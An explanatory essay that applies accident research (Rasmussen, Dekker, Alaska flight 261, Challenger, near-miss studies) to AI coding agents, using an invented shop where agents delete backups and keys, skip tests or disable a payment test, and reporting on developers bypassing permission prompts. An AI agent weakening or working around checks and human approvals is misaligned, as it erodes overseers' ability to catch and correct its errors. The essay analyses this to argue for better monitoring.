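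The following example is invented. Suppose the online shop now has three agents: one deploys new versions of its software, one tests them, and one manages access to its live systems. The developers want to be able to return to the previous version within two minutes if a release goes wrong, which programmers call a rollback. Their written procedure gives each agent a part in this:

- The deployment agent keeps the previous version installed on spare servers for a week.
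- Before every release, the testing agent checks that the previous version will still work with the customer database once the release has changed it.
- The access agent keeps an emergency key ready, with which the deployment agent can repair the live database.

Months go by without a rollback. The spare servers fill up and block a release, so the deployment agent starts deleting the old version once the new one has run for an hour. The agent can rebuild the old version in 15 minutes. The testing agent's check takes 40 minutes and often times out, so the agent runs it once a month. The unused key sets off a security warning every day, so the access agent deletes it and will create another on request if a senior developer approves. Releases keep succeeding, and the shop's developers see nothing wrong.

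Each workaround would do little harm on its own. If the deployment agent alone had changed its practice, a rollback would take about 15 minutes. If the monthly check alone had missed a problem, the deployment agent could repair the database with the emergency key. If the testing agent still checked every release, a rollback would probably not need the key.

Late one Friday, a release renames a database field and, through a separate fault, charges every customer twice. The developer on duty orders a rollback. The deployment agent spends 15 minutes rebuilding the old version, which crashes because it looks for the field under its old name. Changing the name back requires an emergency key, and the senior developer who could approve one is asleep. The rollback takes three hours. If the shop stays open and receives ten orders a minute, it makes about 1,800 double charges, compared with about 20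 in a two-minute rollback.

The example follows the path Snook described. The developers designed the procedure for a tightly coupled emergency, but ordinary releases were loosely coupled and did not need most of it. Each workaround was safe only while the other two agents followed the written procedure. An agent whose only information about the others is that procedure will plan as if they follow it, whether or not it can be said to "assume" anything.

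### How agents differ from aircrews

The agents have one advantage over the F-15 and Black Hawk crews, who could not hear each other. The shop could let each agent read the others' logs before it changed its own practice, though the logs would need to record more than "release succeeded" to be much help.

The three agents may also be copies of one model. This could reduce mismatches, because copies that meet the same obstacle may adapt to it in the same way, just as two helicopter crews on the same wrong frequency can still talk to each other. Using copies would not help in the rollback example, where the agents have different jobs and meet different obstacles. It can also make barriers less independent. If copies of one model ran all three barriers in the earlier double-charge calculation and always missed the same faults, the risk would be one in 200 releases instead of one in 20,000.

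Practice could also drift faster in software work than it did in Provide Comfort, which ran for nearly three years before the shootdown. A software team that releases code twenty times a day has a hundred uneventful releases in a working week, so a workaround could become standard practice before anyone reviews it. Speed also matters in an emergency. The command officer on the AWACS testified that he was still trying to put together a plan and had no idea the pilots would react so fast. Agents that respond to each other within seconds would leave a supervisor even less time. A company that replaces people with agents may therefore tighten the coupling between jobs without changing the written procedure.

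On the other hand, the pressure that makes "rules in daily use" unstable may be weaker for agents. People drop steps partly because they tire of doing them for no visible benefit, which is probably less true of agents.

An agent may also never have read the rule, for example because the procedure is on an internal web page that the agent never receives. The access agent might have deleted the emergency key because nothing in its instructions mentioned rollbacks. Its practice would then have differed from the procedure since its first day, as may have been the case for the Black Hawk pilots who did not know about the second code. It might also have copied the workaround from a note that another agent left. An investigator who finds the key missing should therefore check what the agent's input included before calling the case drift. If the rule was never there, the developers were wrong to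 assume that the agent was following the procedure they had written.

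## 1997 to 2011: Small steps towards the edge of safe operation

Snook explained how daily practice separates from written procedure, but not why it moves towards danger rather than away from it. Rasmussen's earlier paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), suggests a reason. Drawing on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, he argued that ordinary work contains steady pressures towards cheaper and easier methods, and that the pressure towards safety is seldom as steady.

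### Three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first fails economically, and one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they will accept. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and an organisation that crosses it and cannot get back may have an accident.

Inside this space people constantly vary their methods, because conditions change and instructions don't specify every detail. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a fluid. But managers press for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers find easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Together, these pressures make work drift towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they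 continue.

People notice the first two boundaries long before they reach them, through bad accounts or a run of late nights. The safety boundary is much harder to see. As with the shop's payment test, breaking one of several defences has no visible effect, and how far one person can safely go depends on which other defences people have already weakened. Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had dealt with the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking. Each was trying to save time or money, and none could easily see how the others' savings had affected the ship's stability.

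Rasmussen thought that if an extra precaution had prevented the final mistake in such a case, another mistake would very likely have caused the accident later. One ferry accident cannot establish this, but it follows from the model, and it is why he had little faith in chasing individual errors. He also doubted that a wider safety margin would last, since people tend to adapt until they have used it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

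### What an agent does to the workload pressure

Rasmussen assumed that the people who choose a method also feel how much effort it takes. AI agents change this. Suppose a developer at the online shop would need two hours to repair the flaky payment test and two minutes to disable it. A tired developer has an obvious reason to disable it. An agent might need ten minutes to repair the test and ten seconds to disable it, and the developer would hardly notice the difference. In principle, then, agents could weaken the pressure towards workarounds, because they make the proper repair easy as well.

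The developer still has to check the result, though. A repaired test may add a page of unfamiliar code, while a skip mark adds a single line. As agents produce more changes, the risk of overload shifts from writing code to reviewing it, and the easiest way for developers to cope is to read less carefully.

Agents also make workarounds easier to find. A developer may leave a check alone because finding the setting that turns it off would take half an hour. An agent can try a dozen routes in that time. In Rasmussen's terms, it makes many more random movements per hour, so it will find a gap in the defences sooner even if nothing pushes it towards one.

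It is less clear whether anything pushes an agent towards the easier route. But an agent's running time costs money, and a company can pass its cost pressure directly to the agent by setting a budget for each task. The agent's alternatives also matter, as GPT-5's results on the impossible tasks suggest, so a company can probably reduce workarounds by making it easy to report a blocked task.

### The intervals behind flight 261

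Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker presented the crash as an example of drift into failure. The crash shows better than the ferry case how small steps add up.

The aircraft, an MD-83, had a long screw in its tail called a jackscrew. It turned inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing that helps keep the nose level. The nut was made of softer metal than the screw, so its threads wore down. Mechanics greased the jackscrew to slow the wear, and from time to time they measured the play between screw and nut to track it. On flight 261 the threads gave way completely, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch.

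The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took the following intervals from the airline's records. From 1988 some were in calendar months, which the board converted into approximate flight hours.

| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | No change recorded |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | No change recorded |
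| 1994 | 1,600 | No change recorded |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how little analysis supported these changes. Investigators could not find out what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for lengthening the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994. In 1996 the airline cited the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. The manufacturer had earlier recommended 600 to 900 hours, but the group that chose the new figure had not considered the old one, and the design engineers did not know about the change.

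At the aircraft's last wear check, in September 1997, a mechanic and an inspector measured the play at 0.040 inches (1 mm), exactly the limit, and the inspector wrote that the nut should be replaced. Three days later the lead mechanic on another shift crossed this out because the reading was within the limit, and ordered a recheck. Five measurements came to about 0.033 inches, and the aircraft went back into service. Its next check was not due until March 2000.

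In the manufacturer's tests, this kind of jackscrew wore by about a thousandth of an inch per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, the play would have reached between 0.042 and 0.049 inches after the nearly 9,000 hours before the crash, and the nut would have been due for replacement at the next check. Instead, the threads wore away completely because they had not been getting enough grease. The long gap between checks was so dangerous because the greasing had also failed, which is broadly consistent with Rasmussen's account of interacting defences.

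Dekker wrote of the changes in the inspection interval, which the FAA had accepted, "No rules were violated, no laws broken." But in 1997 the airline skipped the signatures its own procedure required when it switched to a different grease for the jackscrew. *Alaska Airlines Flight 261*, a case study of the accident, also lists falsified maintenance records. The mechanic who last greased the jackscrew thought the job took about an hour, while Boeing, which by then owned the manufacturer, estimated four and a half hours. When investigators asked how he knew that he had done it properly, he answered, "I don't." According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a summary of the accident, dry residue had plugged the passage that carried grease into the nut.

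The NTSB named insufficient greasing as the cause of the wear and listed the longer intervals as contributing factors. The Flight 261 accident therefore involved both officially approved drift and bad maintenance, and Dekker's version gives too little weight to the maintenance.

### Dekker's five features

Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) argued that failure comes from the same web of relationships that makes an organisation successful. His 2013 chapter, *Drifting into failure*, lists the book's five features of drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitive dependence on initial conditions, unruly technology, and a protective structure that contributes to the failure. Some of these features fit AI agents much better than others.

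Scarcity and competition force an organisation to stay safe and stay in business at once. Dekker adds that managers get good information about the business but poor information about safety. An airline can easily work out what it saves by greasing a part less often, but not how much safety it gives up. Companies that use agents have the same problem. The online shop can count the features its agents deliver each week, but it has no comparable number that falls when a test disappears. This part of Dekker's account fits the shop well, although it explains why the developers put up with a workaround better than why the agent found it.

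In the small steps Dekker describes, as at NASA, each new norm becomes the starting point for the next. The shop's managers could easily drift the same way, letting an agent first edit tests, then merge minor changes, then merge all changes. But the agent's own steps may be large. It can disable every test in a single edit, and its behaviour may change suddenly when the supplier replaces the underlying model.

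Some of Alaska's drift came from flying its aircraft more, without any further change to the maintenance schedule. In 1996 the airline extended the time between wear checks from 26 months to 30, an increase of 15 per cent, but because it was also flying more, the flight hours between checks rose by about half. The NTSB noted that no other US carrier had set this interval in months without also limiting the hours. An organisation that reviews its agents' permissions every six months has the same problem, because if the agents' workload grows tenfold, so does the amount of work they do between reviews. It could avoid this by scheduling a review after a set number of agent runs.

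In mathematics, sensitivity to initial conditions means that two almost identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. Dekker uses the term more loosely, for a small early change that later turns out to matter, such as NASA's reclassification of foam damage as a maintenance issue. Nobody can rerun the shuttle programme without that change to find out whether the outcome depended on it. Agents are easier to study, because a team can run the same task a hundred times, change one line of the instructions, run it a hundred times more and compare the results. This would test the agent's sensitivity but not the company's, since the company's history can't be rerun.

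By unruly technology, Dekker means technology that people understand part by part but cannot fully predict in use. The jackscrew's designers, for example, expected it to last 30,000 flight hours, but soon after the first aircraft of this family entered service in 1965, airlines reported six that were wearing between five and eight times as fast as the similar part on an older model. This feature fits agents best, because a supplier's tests cannot cover every combination of code, tools and instructions that an agent will meet. Agents may be even harder to predict than the jackscrew, because an agent may behave well on one task and badly on the next with no measurable warning, whereas wear on a nut builds up gradually and a mechanic can measure it.

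The protective structure around flight 261 included the manufacturer and the FAA. The FAA inspector responsible for the airline said of the change of grease: "I don't know that anybody caught that or noticed it." The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported the NTSB's conclusion that the agency's surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. These failures show that the FAA was a weak barrier. Dekker makes the stronger claim that protective bodies can help cause the drift. The manufacturer's 3,600-hour recommendation supports this, because the airline used it to justify greasing the part less often.

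The same distinction applies to a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions. A reviewing model that misses a disabled test is a weak barrier, but it contributes to drift only if people relax because of it, for instance if the shop's developers stop reading changes it has passed. A company can check for this by comparing how carefully its developers read changes before and after it introduced the model.

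### Seeing drift only in hindsight

Dekker concedes that a slide into disaster is "easy to see and depict in retrospect". Grotan (2011) goes further in *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience*, accepting that drift and normalisation of deviance are powerful metaphors for explaining a failure but adding that without an accident the clues are fuzzier, or missing altogether. People at the time did not know which of many small changes would matter, as an investigator does afterwards.

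Flight 261 provides good evidence for this objection. When Alaska lengthened its maintenance intervals in 1996, it reviewed the records of five aircraft to find tasks that should not wait so long. It found two, greasing some wing doors and greasing the elevator hinges, and gave them shorter intervals. The airline was looking for the sort of danger that destroyed flight 261, but its records led it to other tasks.

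Hindsight also seems to have made Dekker's own account neater than the events were. He wrote that the greasing interval rose to 1,000 hours in 1987, but according to the accident report it fell that year, from 700 hours to 500. He measured the drift from the 300 to 350 hours in the original certification documents, which makes the final interval more than seven times as long, but it is about five times as long as Alaska's own figure in 1987. The drift was real either way, but someone who knows the outcome can make it look steadier than it was by choosing the starting point and leaving out a reversal.

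Still, some of the warnings were clear without hindsight. In 1984 the manufacturer told airlines about three badly worn jackscrews, two of them with dry grease, and urged them to grease the part every 600 hours. It repeated the advice in a letter in September 1991, after another airline had reported a worn nut, and the NTSB confirmed that Alaska's maintenance department received that letter. Alaska was then greasing every 1,200 hours, and three years later it moved to 1,600. The letter also contained a survey in which operators of the MD-80 family greased the part every 804 hours on average. Three weeks after the crash, The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) made a similar comparison, which the airline could have made years earlier. The survey was less alarming about the older DC-9, whose operators waited 1,329 hours and reported slightly less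 wear. Even so, anyone at Alaska who compared the letter with the maintenance schedule would have seen that the airline was moving away from the manufacturer's advice, though not how close it was to an accident.

### Whether the theory could be wrong

A more damaging criticism is that drift fits every accident. It can explain an accident even when staff followed the rules, because the rules themselves can be said to have drifted, as with the inspection intervals. A regulator that approved becomes part of the problem, as does one that objected too weakly to change anything. *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, a blog post about a study of New Zealand's Pike River mine disaster, accuses the study's researchers of accepting Dekker's idea without question and then making the event fit it. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls drift "a mystifying construct" that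 ignores, among other things, the principles of engineering design. Flight 261 partly supports this criticism. The airline could have drifted just as far without killing anybody if the aircraft had been able to survive the nut losing all its threads, but the NTSB pointed out that it had no mechanism to prevent catastrophe in that case.

Parts of the theory can be tested. Dekker claims that accidents do not follow from monumentally bad decisions, so a crash caused by one reckless order would count against the theory. He also claims that in very safe systems accidents follow normal work rather than incidents. The worn jackscrews that other airlines reported in 1984 and 1990 look like a counterexample, because they had the same kind of damage years before the crash. The five features as a set are much harder to refute, because Dekker gives no rule for deciding when an organisation lacks one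 of them. They are more useful as a list of things to look for than as an explanation.

Research that studies only accidents misses the organisations that drift and never have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 companies drift over ten years and 20 do not, and that one company in 20 has a serious accident in each group. Researchers who study only the accidents will find five, four of them at companies that had drifted. Drift will look like the main cause, although it made no difference to the risk. Alaska had the second-longest interval between wear checks among operators of its aircraft type and close relatives, so at least one airline had a longer interval, yet the accident happened at Alaska. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) argues that safety research should study work rather than accidents, which would include companies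 that drift without having an accident.

### When adaptation succeeds

Hollnagel and other researchers in resilience engineering, who study how organisations cope with disturbances, think the successes missing from accident investigations matter most. Provan (2019) explains that Hollnagel calls this approach "Safety-II" and that it starts from the fact that systems usually succeed. People keep them working by adjusting to conditions that the rules did not foresee, and the same adjustments occasionally go wrong. Rasmussen made a related point when he noted that civil servants can strike by following every rule. An investigator who starts from an accident and labels each earlier adjustment as drift leaves out the thousands of days when similar adjustments kept things running.

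Alaska's wear checks show how hard it is to tell a sensible economy from the start of something dangerous. In 1985 the manufacturer recommended a check every 7,000 hours, and Alaska was doing one every 5,000. In 1988 the airline extended its interval to 6,400 hours. That was still more cautious than the recommendation, so a manager could fairly have called it sensible, and nothing about the step itself marked it as dangerous. The next extension, to 9,550 hours, went well past the recommendation, and the NTSB later concluded that even 7,000 had been too long.

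Agents make useful adjustments too. If the server that supplies a software library is down, an agent may fetch the same version from another approved source without harming the shop. A ban on all workarounds would stop agents from doing this as well as from disabling the payment test. Dekker is also less gloomy about small steps than the title of his book suggests. He describes them as experiments that are easy to reverse, and recommends bringing in people from other workplaces, who may notice what insiders no longer see. For the shop, that might mean having a developer from another team read a week of agent logs.

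### Measuring drift before an accident

The best reply to the critics would be to measure drift while it is happening. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulates Rasmussen's account on a computer, and an organisation under pressure to improve its performance moves towards the safety boundary as he described. This shows that his account is consistent, but not that real organisations behave this way, because the simulation's builders put the pressures in. Wiig, in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, suggests looking for evidence outside the organisation, in reports from patients and their families. They see a hospital's work directly but have not grown used to its habits, so a pattern in their reports may give warning of drift before anyone has come to serious harm.

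Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." On Flight 261, the play between the screw and the nut was a direct measure of the shrinking margin. But until July 2000 airlines did not have to record readings that were within the limits, which would have shown how fast a nut was wearing. The readings were not very reliable either. In NTSB tests, some of the measuring tools that Alaska had made itself gave readings up to 0.005 inches lower than Boeing's.

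A software team can do better, since its systems already log most of what happens. The team could decide in advance which barriers every release should pass, then record how many each release passes. If that number falls over several months and nobody has decided that it should, the team is drifting. With this definition, the team can identify drift without waiting for an accident, and it can also find that it isn't drifting.

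To learn whether the missing barriers mattered, the shop would also have to compare the faults that reached customers from releases with all their barriers and from releases missing some, adjusting for differences in size and difficulty. A team trying to tell drift from learning needs both measurements, because a barrier that never catches anything may be safe to remove.

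## 1988 to 2023: What repeated success shows about safety

A team that removes a barrier and has no accident will be tempted to conclude that it never needed the barrier. Starbuck and Milliken described where this reasoning can lead in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). After a run of good results, managers come to see a safety measure as waste and trim it a little. If the good results continue, they trim it again, and they discover that they have cut too much only when something breaks.

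*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a manager of the shuttle's boosters who said after the Challenger disaster that NASA had been taking "essentially the same risk" on every flight since the first O-ring erosion. The risk was probably higher on the last flight because the joints were much colder. Even if it wasn't, NASA had not learned from the earlier flights how large the risk was.

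### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and only failure clearly changed the ratings. The NASA participants showed this pattern too.

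The researchers then tested whether near misses change what people do. Screenshots in Dillon and Tinsley's *Electronic Companion* (2008) show that both groups in one experiment received the same data about failures, but only one also received a paragraph about near misses. In the simulation, participants entered daily operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Those who knew about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option.

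This could be rational, because someone who hears that others took a risk and came to no harm has some reason to think the risk is smaller than they had assumed. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability according to how well each possible explanation predicted the new evidence. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. If so, telling a team the correct failure rate may not help much, because the team can accept the figure and still feel safe.

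These experiments cover only part of what Vaughan described. They show how near misses affect one person's judgement in an artificial task, whereas NASA's engineers discussed O-ring damage with each other for years. But they do support the idea that people become comfortable with a risk after surviving it, which studies of accidents can only infer afterwards.

The effect also depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), a later paper on hazards such as hurricanes, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Staff at the online shop could describe the same incident as "the backup worked" or "we nearly lost the orders".

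Airlines seem to learn from some near misses and ignore others. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of data from 1990 to 2007. The airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that people already knew could cause accidents. Few software teams are likely to have such a category for a skipped test.

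One of the study's examples is Southwest Airlines flight 1455, which ran off a runway at Burbank, California, on 5 March 2000, crashed through a metal blast fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway, where the same landing would have looked like another success.

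### Evidence from high-risk industries

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for research on normalisation of deviance and kept 33 papers. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine about energy and other process industries, and ten about other fields, including aviation, rail and firefighting. They identified seven themes, including production pressure, culture and a lack of negative consequences.

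Heimann describes a cycle in which an organisation starts with cautious rules and has few accidents, so its managers focus on the cost of caution. Staff then take shortcuts until there is a major failure. In another study, pilots with more experience of bad weather took more risks in it than less experienced colleagues.

Some papers also suggest that adding a barrier can encourage people to neglect the older ones, because they treat the new barrier as a solution when its designers meant it as a last resort. Rasmussen had a similar worry about wider safety margins.

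The review is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Twenty-one of the 33 relied on secondary data, and seven of the others were case studies. Only one researcher coded the material, and the team did not score the quality of the papers. A more serious weakness is that every paper had already applied the concept of normalisation of deviance to its industry, so the review has the same selection problem as research that studies only accidents. The review's finding of a lack of negative consequences is also unsurprising, because that lack is part of the concept's definition.

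The pattern varied between industries too. Risk normalisation, in which people become less sensitive to danger, is central to the review's model, but the reviewers found this theme in only three of the 14 healthcare papers, compared with eight of the nine on energy and process industries. The safer conclusion is that researchers in every sector have found the concept useful. Barkett and colleagues go further, citing the review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector.

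In their review, Sedlar and colleagues call for experiments, including some with fictional scenarios. Dillon and Tinsley had already published experiments of this kind, but they called their subject near misses, and the review's search terms covered only normalisation of deviance and of risk.

### An agent, a reviewer and a backup

A clean record can reveal little about safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the online shop lets an agent change its live customer database. The agent makes a harmful error once in 1,000 actions. A developer reviews every change and misses one error in 20. When an error gets through, the shop restores the data from a backup, which fails one time in 100. Multiplying these figures, as in the double-charge example, gives an accident chance of 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/100 per action, or one in two million.

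At 2,000 actions a month, the shop would wait an average of 1,000 months, or about 83 years, for an accident. If it drops the review, the chance of an accident rises to one in 100,000 per action and the average wait falls to 50 months. Over two years without review, the agent would take 48,000 actions, and the shop should expect 0.48 accidents. The chance of having none is e^−0.48, or about 62 per cent.

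| Actions a month | Barriers | Average wait for an accident | Chance of two years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Review and backup | 1,000 months | 98% |
| 2,000 | Backup only | 50 months | 62% |
| 100,000 | Review and backup | 20 months | 30% |
| 100,000 | Backup only | 1 month | Almost zero |

If 100 shops dropped the review at the lower volume, about 62 of them would still have a clean record two years later. Each of those 62 could present its record as proof that the review had been a waste of time, although all 100 had made accidents 20 times more likely by dropping it.

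In the third row of the table, a shop keeps both barriers while its agent's workload grows from 2,000 to 100,000 actions a month, and the average wait for an accident is 20 months. That is shorter than if the shop had dropped the review at the old volume, even though nobody has broken or relaxed a rule.

A clean record is evidence of safety, though often very weak evidence, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Suppose a manager at the shop thinks the review is equally likely to do nothing or to be as valuable as in the table. If it does nothing, the accident rate will stay at one in two million without it. Two clean years without the review, at 2,000 actions a month, have a probability of 98 per cent if the review does nothing and 62 per cent if it matters. The manager's confidence that the review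 is useless should therefore rise from 50 to about 61 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify dropping it.

### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when an operation has not yet harmed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use a formula known as the rule of three, which they credited to Hanley. If n patients have had the operation without a particular complication, and n is greater than 30, the 95 per cent upper bound on the complication's rate is about 3/n.

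The formula comes from the chance of n harmless trials in a row. If each trial causes harm with probability p, that chance is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^−pn when p is small. It falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so p is about 3/n. If p were any higher, n harmless trials in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

After two years without the review, the shop has recorded 48,000 harmless actions, and the rule gives an upper bound of one accident in 16,000. The true rate in the example is one in 100,000, so the record cannot rule out a rate six times the true one. The shop would need 300,000 harmless actions to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, which would take twelve and a half years at 2,000 a month. It would need six million, or 250 years, to show that the rate is below one in two million, the rate with the review in place.

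NASA had much less evidence. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That is slightly too few flights for the rule, but an exact calculation gives a similar upper bound of about 12 per cent, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. If the engineers were right, NASA had a 79 per cent chance of completing those 24 flights safely, so the record could hardly settle the disagreement.

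*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule becomes too pessimistic when people combine several probabilities. For example, the shop might plant 300 errors, all of which its reviewers catch, and then run 300 test restores, all of which succeed. The rule gives an upper bound of one failure in 100 for each barrier. Multiplying the two bounds gives a joint failure rate of up to one in 10,000. But if each barrier really failed once in 100 times, the chance of both tests finding no failures would be only 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or one in 400, so the combined figure is far more cautious than a 95 per cent bound should be.

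*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using existing knowledge instead of relying on a cautious bound alone. Suppose other companies' records suggest one accident in 100,000 actions, and the shop gives them the same weight as 100,000 actions of its own. After 48,000 harmless actions, it has the equivalent of one accident in 148,000, so its best estimate of the risk falls by about a third.

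This is a better guide for a decision than the bound of one in 16,000, but only if the starting estimate is sound. A team that already feels too safe could choose a low one and then treat its clean record as confirmation, so it would be wise to take the estimate from outside the team.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

These figures assume that the barriers fail independently, that error rates stay constant, and that someone notices any harm. An organisation using agents could easily violate all three assumptions.

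Using copies of one model can weaken independence even if they share only some blind spots. Suppose the shop replaces its human reviewer with a second copy of the agent's model. When developers test it with planted errors, the new reviewer also misses one in 20. But one in ten of the agent's own errors comes from a misunderstanding that both copies share, for example about which customer records are duplicates. The reviewer misses all of those and one in 20 of the rest, so it misses 14.5 per cent of the agent's errors. The average wait for an accident falls from 1,000 months to about 345. If half the errors came from shared misunderstandings, it would fall to about 95 months.

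The developers' test would not reveal this, because people had chosen the errors. They would need to test the reviewer on mistakes the agent itself had made. A different model might share fewer of those mistakes, but the shop would have to measure that too.

A backup can also depend on the agent. If the agent has permission to delete backups, a single misunderstanding may destroy both the data and the copy. If only one error in 100 does this, the chance that the backup will fail roughly doubles.

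Error rates change when the supplier updates the model or the shop gives the agent harder work. If an agent has corrected addresses for two years without incident, that is little evidence of how safely it would issue refunds. Barkett and colleagues recommend that every new generation of AI systems have its own safety evidence and that companies treat earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof". This also makes sense for a company that uses agents, because one model's record does not automatically apply to its replacement.

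Harm can also go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless. It advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the shop notices only half of its accidents, the upper bound doubles from one in 16,000 to one in 8,000. An agent could remove loyalty points from customers' accounts for months without anyone noticing, and the shop's accident count would stay at zero.

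### What high volume changes

The more often an agent acts, the less time its organisation is likely to have to drift before an accident. Without the review, a shop whose agent takes 2,000 actions a month could easily go several years before its first accident, while one whose agent takes 100,000 should expect about one a month. The second shop may discover its mistake before skipping the review becomes a habit, but the accident may also happen before its next quarterly safety meeting.

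High volume also produces evidence faster. Suppose the manager who gave even odds to the review being useless works at the busier shop. The chance of three months without an accident would be 86 per cent if the review did nothing and 5 per cent if it mattered. After three accident-free months, the manager could be about 95 per cent sure the review was unnecessary, compared with 61 per cent after two years at the quieter shop.

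This again assumes that the shop can learn little about the outcome of one action from the previous one. Agents often repeat the same action, which breaks that assumption. If 90,000 of the 100,000 actions are the same harmless update to a delivery date, the shop learns from them that this update works, but very little about the other 10,000 actions. The shop should count different kinds of action separately.

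However, the shop can gather evidence from the errors its barriers catch instead of waiting for accidents, which do more harm. With both barriers in place and 100,000 actions a month, the agent makes about 100 errors. The reviewer catches about 95 of them, and the shop repairs nearly all of the other five from the backup. If someone records these events, the team can estimate the agent's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate within a few months, whereas the average wait for an accident is 20 months.

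The Georgetown article gives a real example, using one month of data on aircraft moving on the ground at four US airports. None had a collision between two aircraft on its taxiways, so by that measure they were equally safe. But the monitoring equipment recorded aircraft that came within three seconds of a possible collision. There were eight such cases in 148,883 interactions at New York's Kennedy airport, and five in 16,433 at Memphis. The Memphis rate was almost six times as high, although five cases are too few for a precise comparison.

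The counts still need interpretation. The article states that near-collisions were 31 per cent more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but its own figures, 21 in 253,360 interactions at Atlanta and six in 64,607 at Minneapolis, make Atlanta's rate slightly lower. The researchers also ask whether frequent close encounters indicate danger or controllers' skill at handling aircraft close together. Similarly, when a software team catches more errors, the agent may be getting worse or the reviewer may be getting better.

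Dropping the review weakens both the team's protection and its evidence about errors. The shop now learns of an error only after it has damaged live data, and the only evidence left is the log of restores. At 2,000 actions a month, even that log would give plenty of warning, because the shop would need the backup about twice a month instead of about once every ten months. On average, 99 restores would succeed before the first one failed. A manager could take those restores as a sign that customers' data is in danger or as evidence that the backup works.

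## 2025 to spring 2026: Teams let agents act with fewer checks

The shop's manager dropped the review in a single decision, but people who use coding agents mostly give up their checks more gradually, often by clicking "don't ask again" while doing other work. Anthropic's data on Claude Code show how far this had gone by mid-2026, but don't always show the reasons for it.

### Ways to stop the prompts

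Claude Code's original approval prompts kept developers from starting a large task and walking away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Developers found several ways to reduce the interruptions. An allow rule approves one kind of command in advance, while `--dangerously-skip-permissions` turns off all the prompts. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar setting that users can switch on by typing `--yolo`, according to *2025*, a programmer's review of the year (Willison, 2025).

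Allow rules differ greatly in how much they permit. A rule for a code formatter lets the agent tidy files, while a rule for Python lets it run any Python program, including one that deletes files, which is close to allowing everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It puts rules that allow any shell command at 5 per cent, and rules as broad as the Python one at another 43 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

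None of this necessarily breaks a rule, since Anthropic supplies these settings and a developer working alone can choose their own procedure. But if a company requires a person to approve each command, a developer who uses the Python rule is working around that procedure. At the software company Gusto, permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely, so the company adopted auto mode, which uses a second model as reviewer. The engineers had much the same reason to bypass checks as the nurses who typed in wristband numbers.

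### What people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97 per cent. These figures alone do not show carelessness, because if two requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.8 per cent. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read them, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a permission prompt does.

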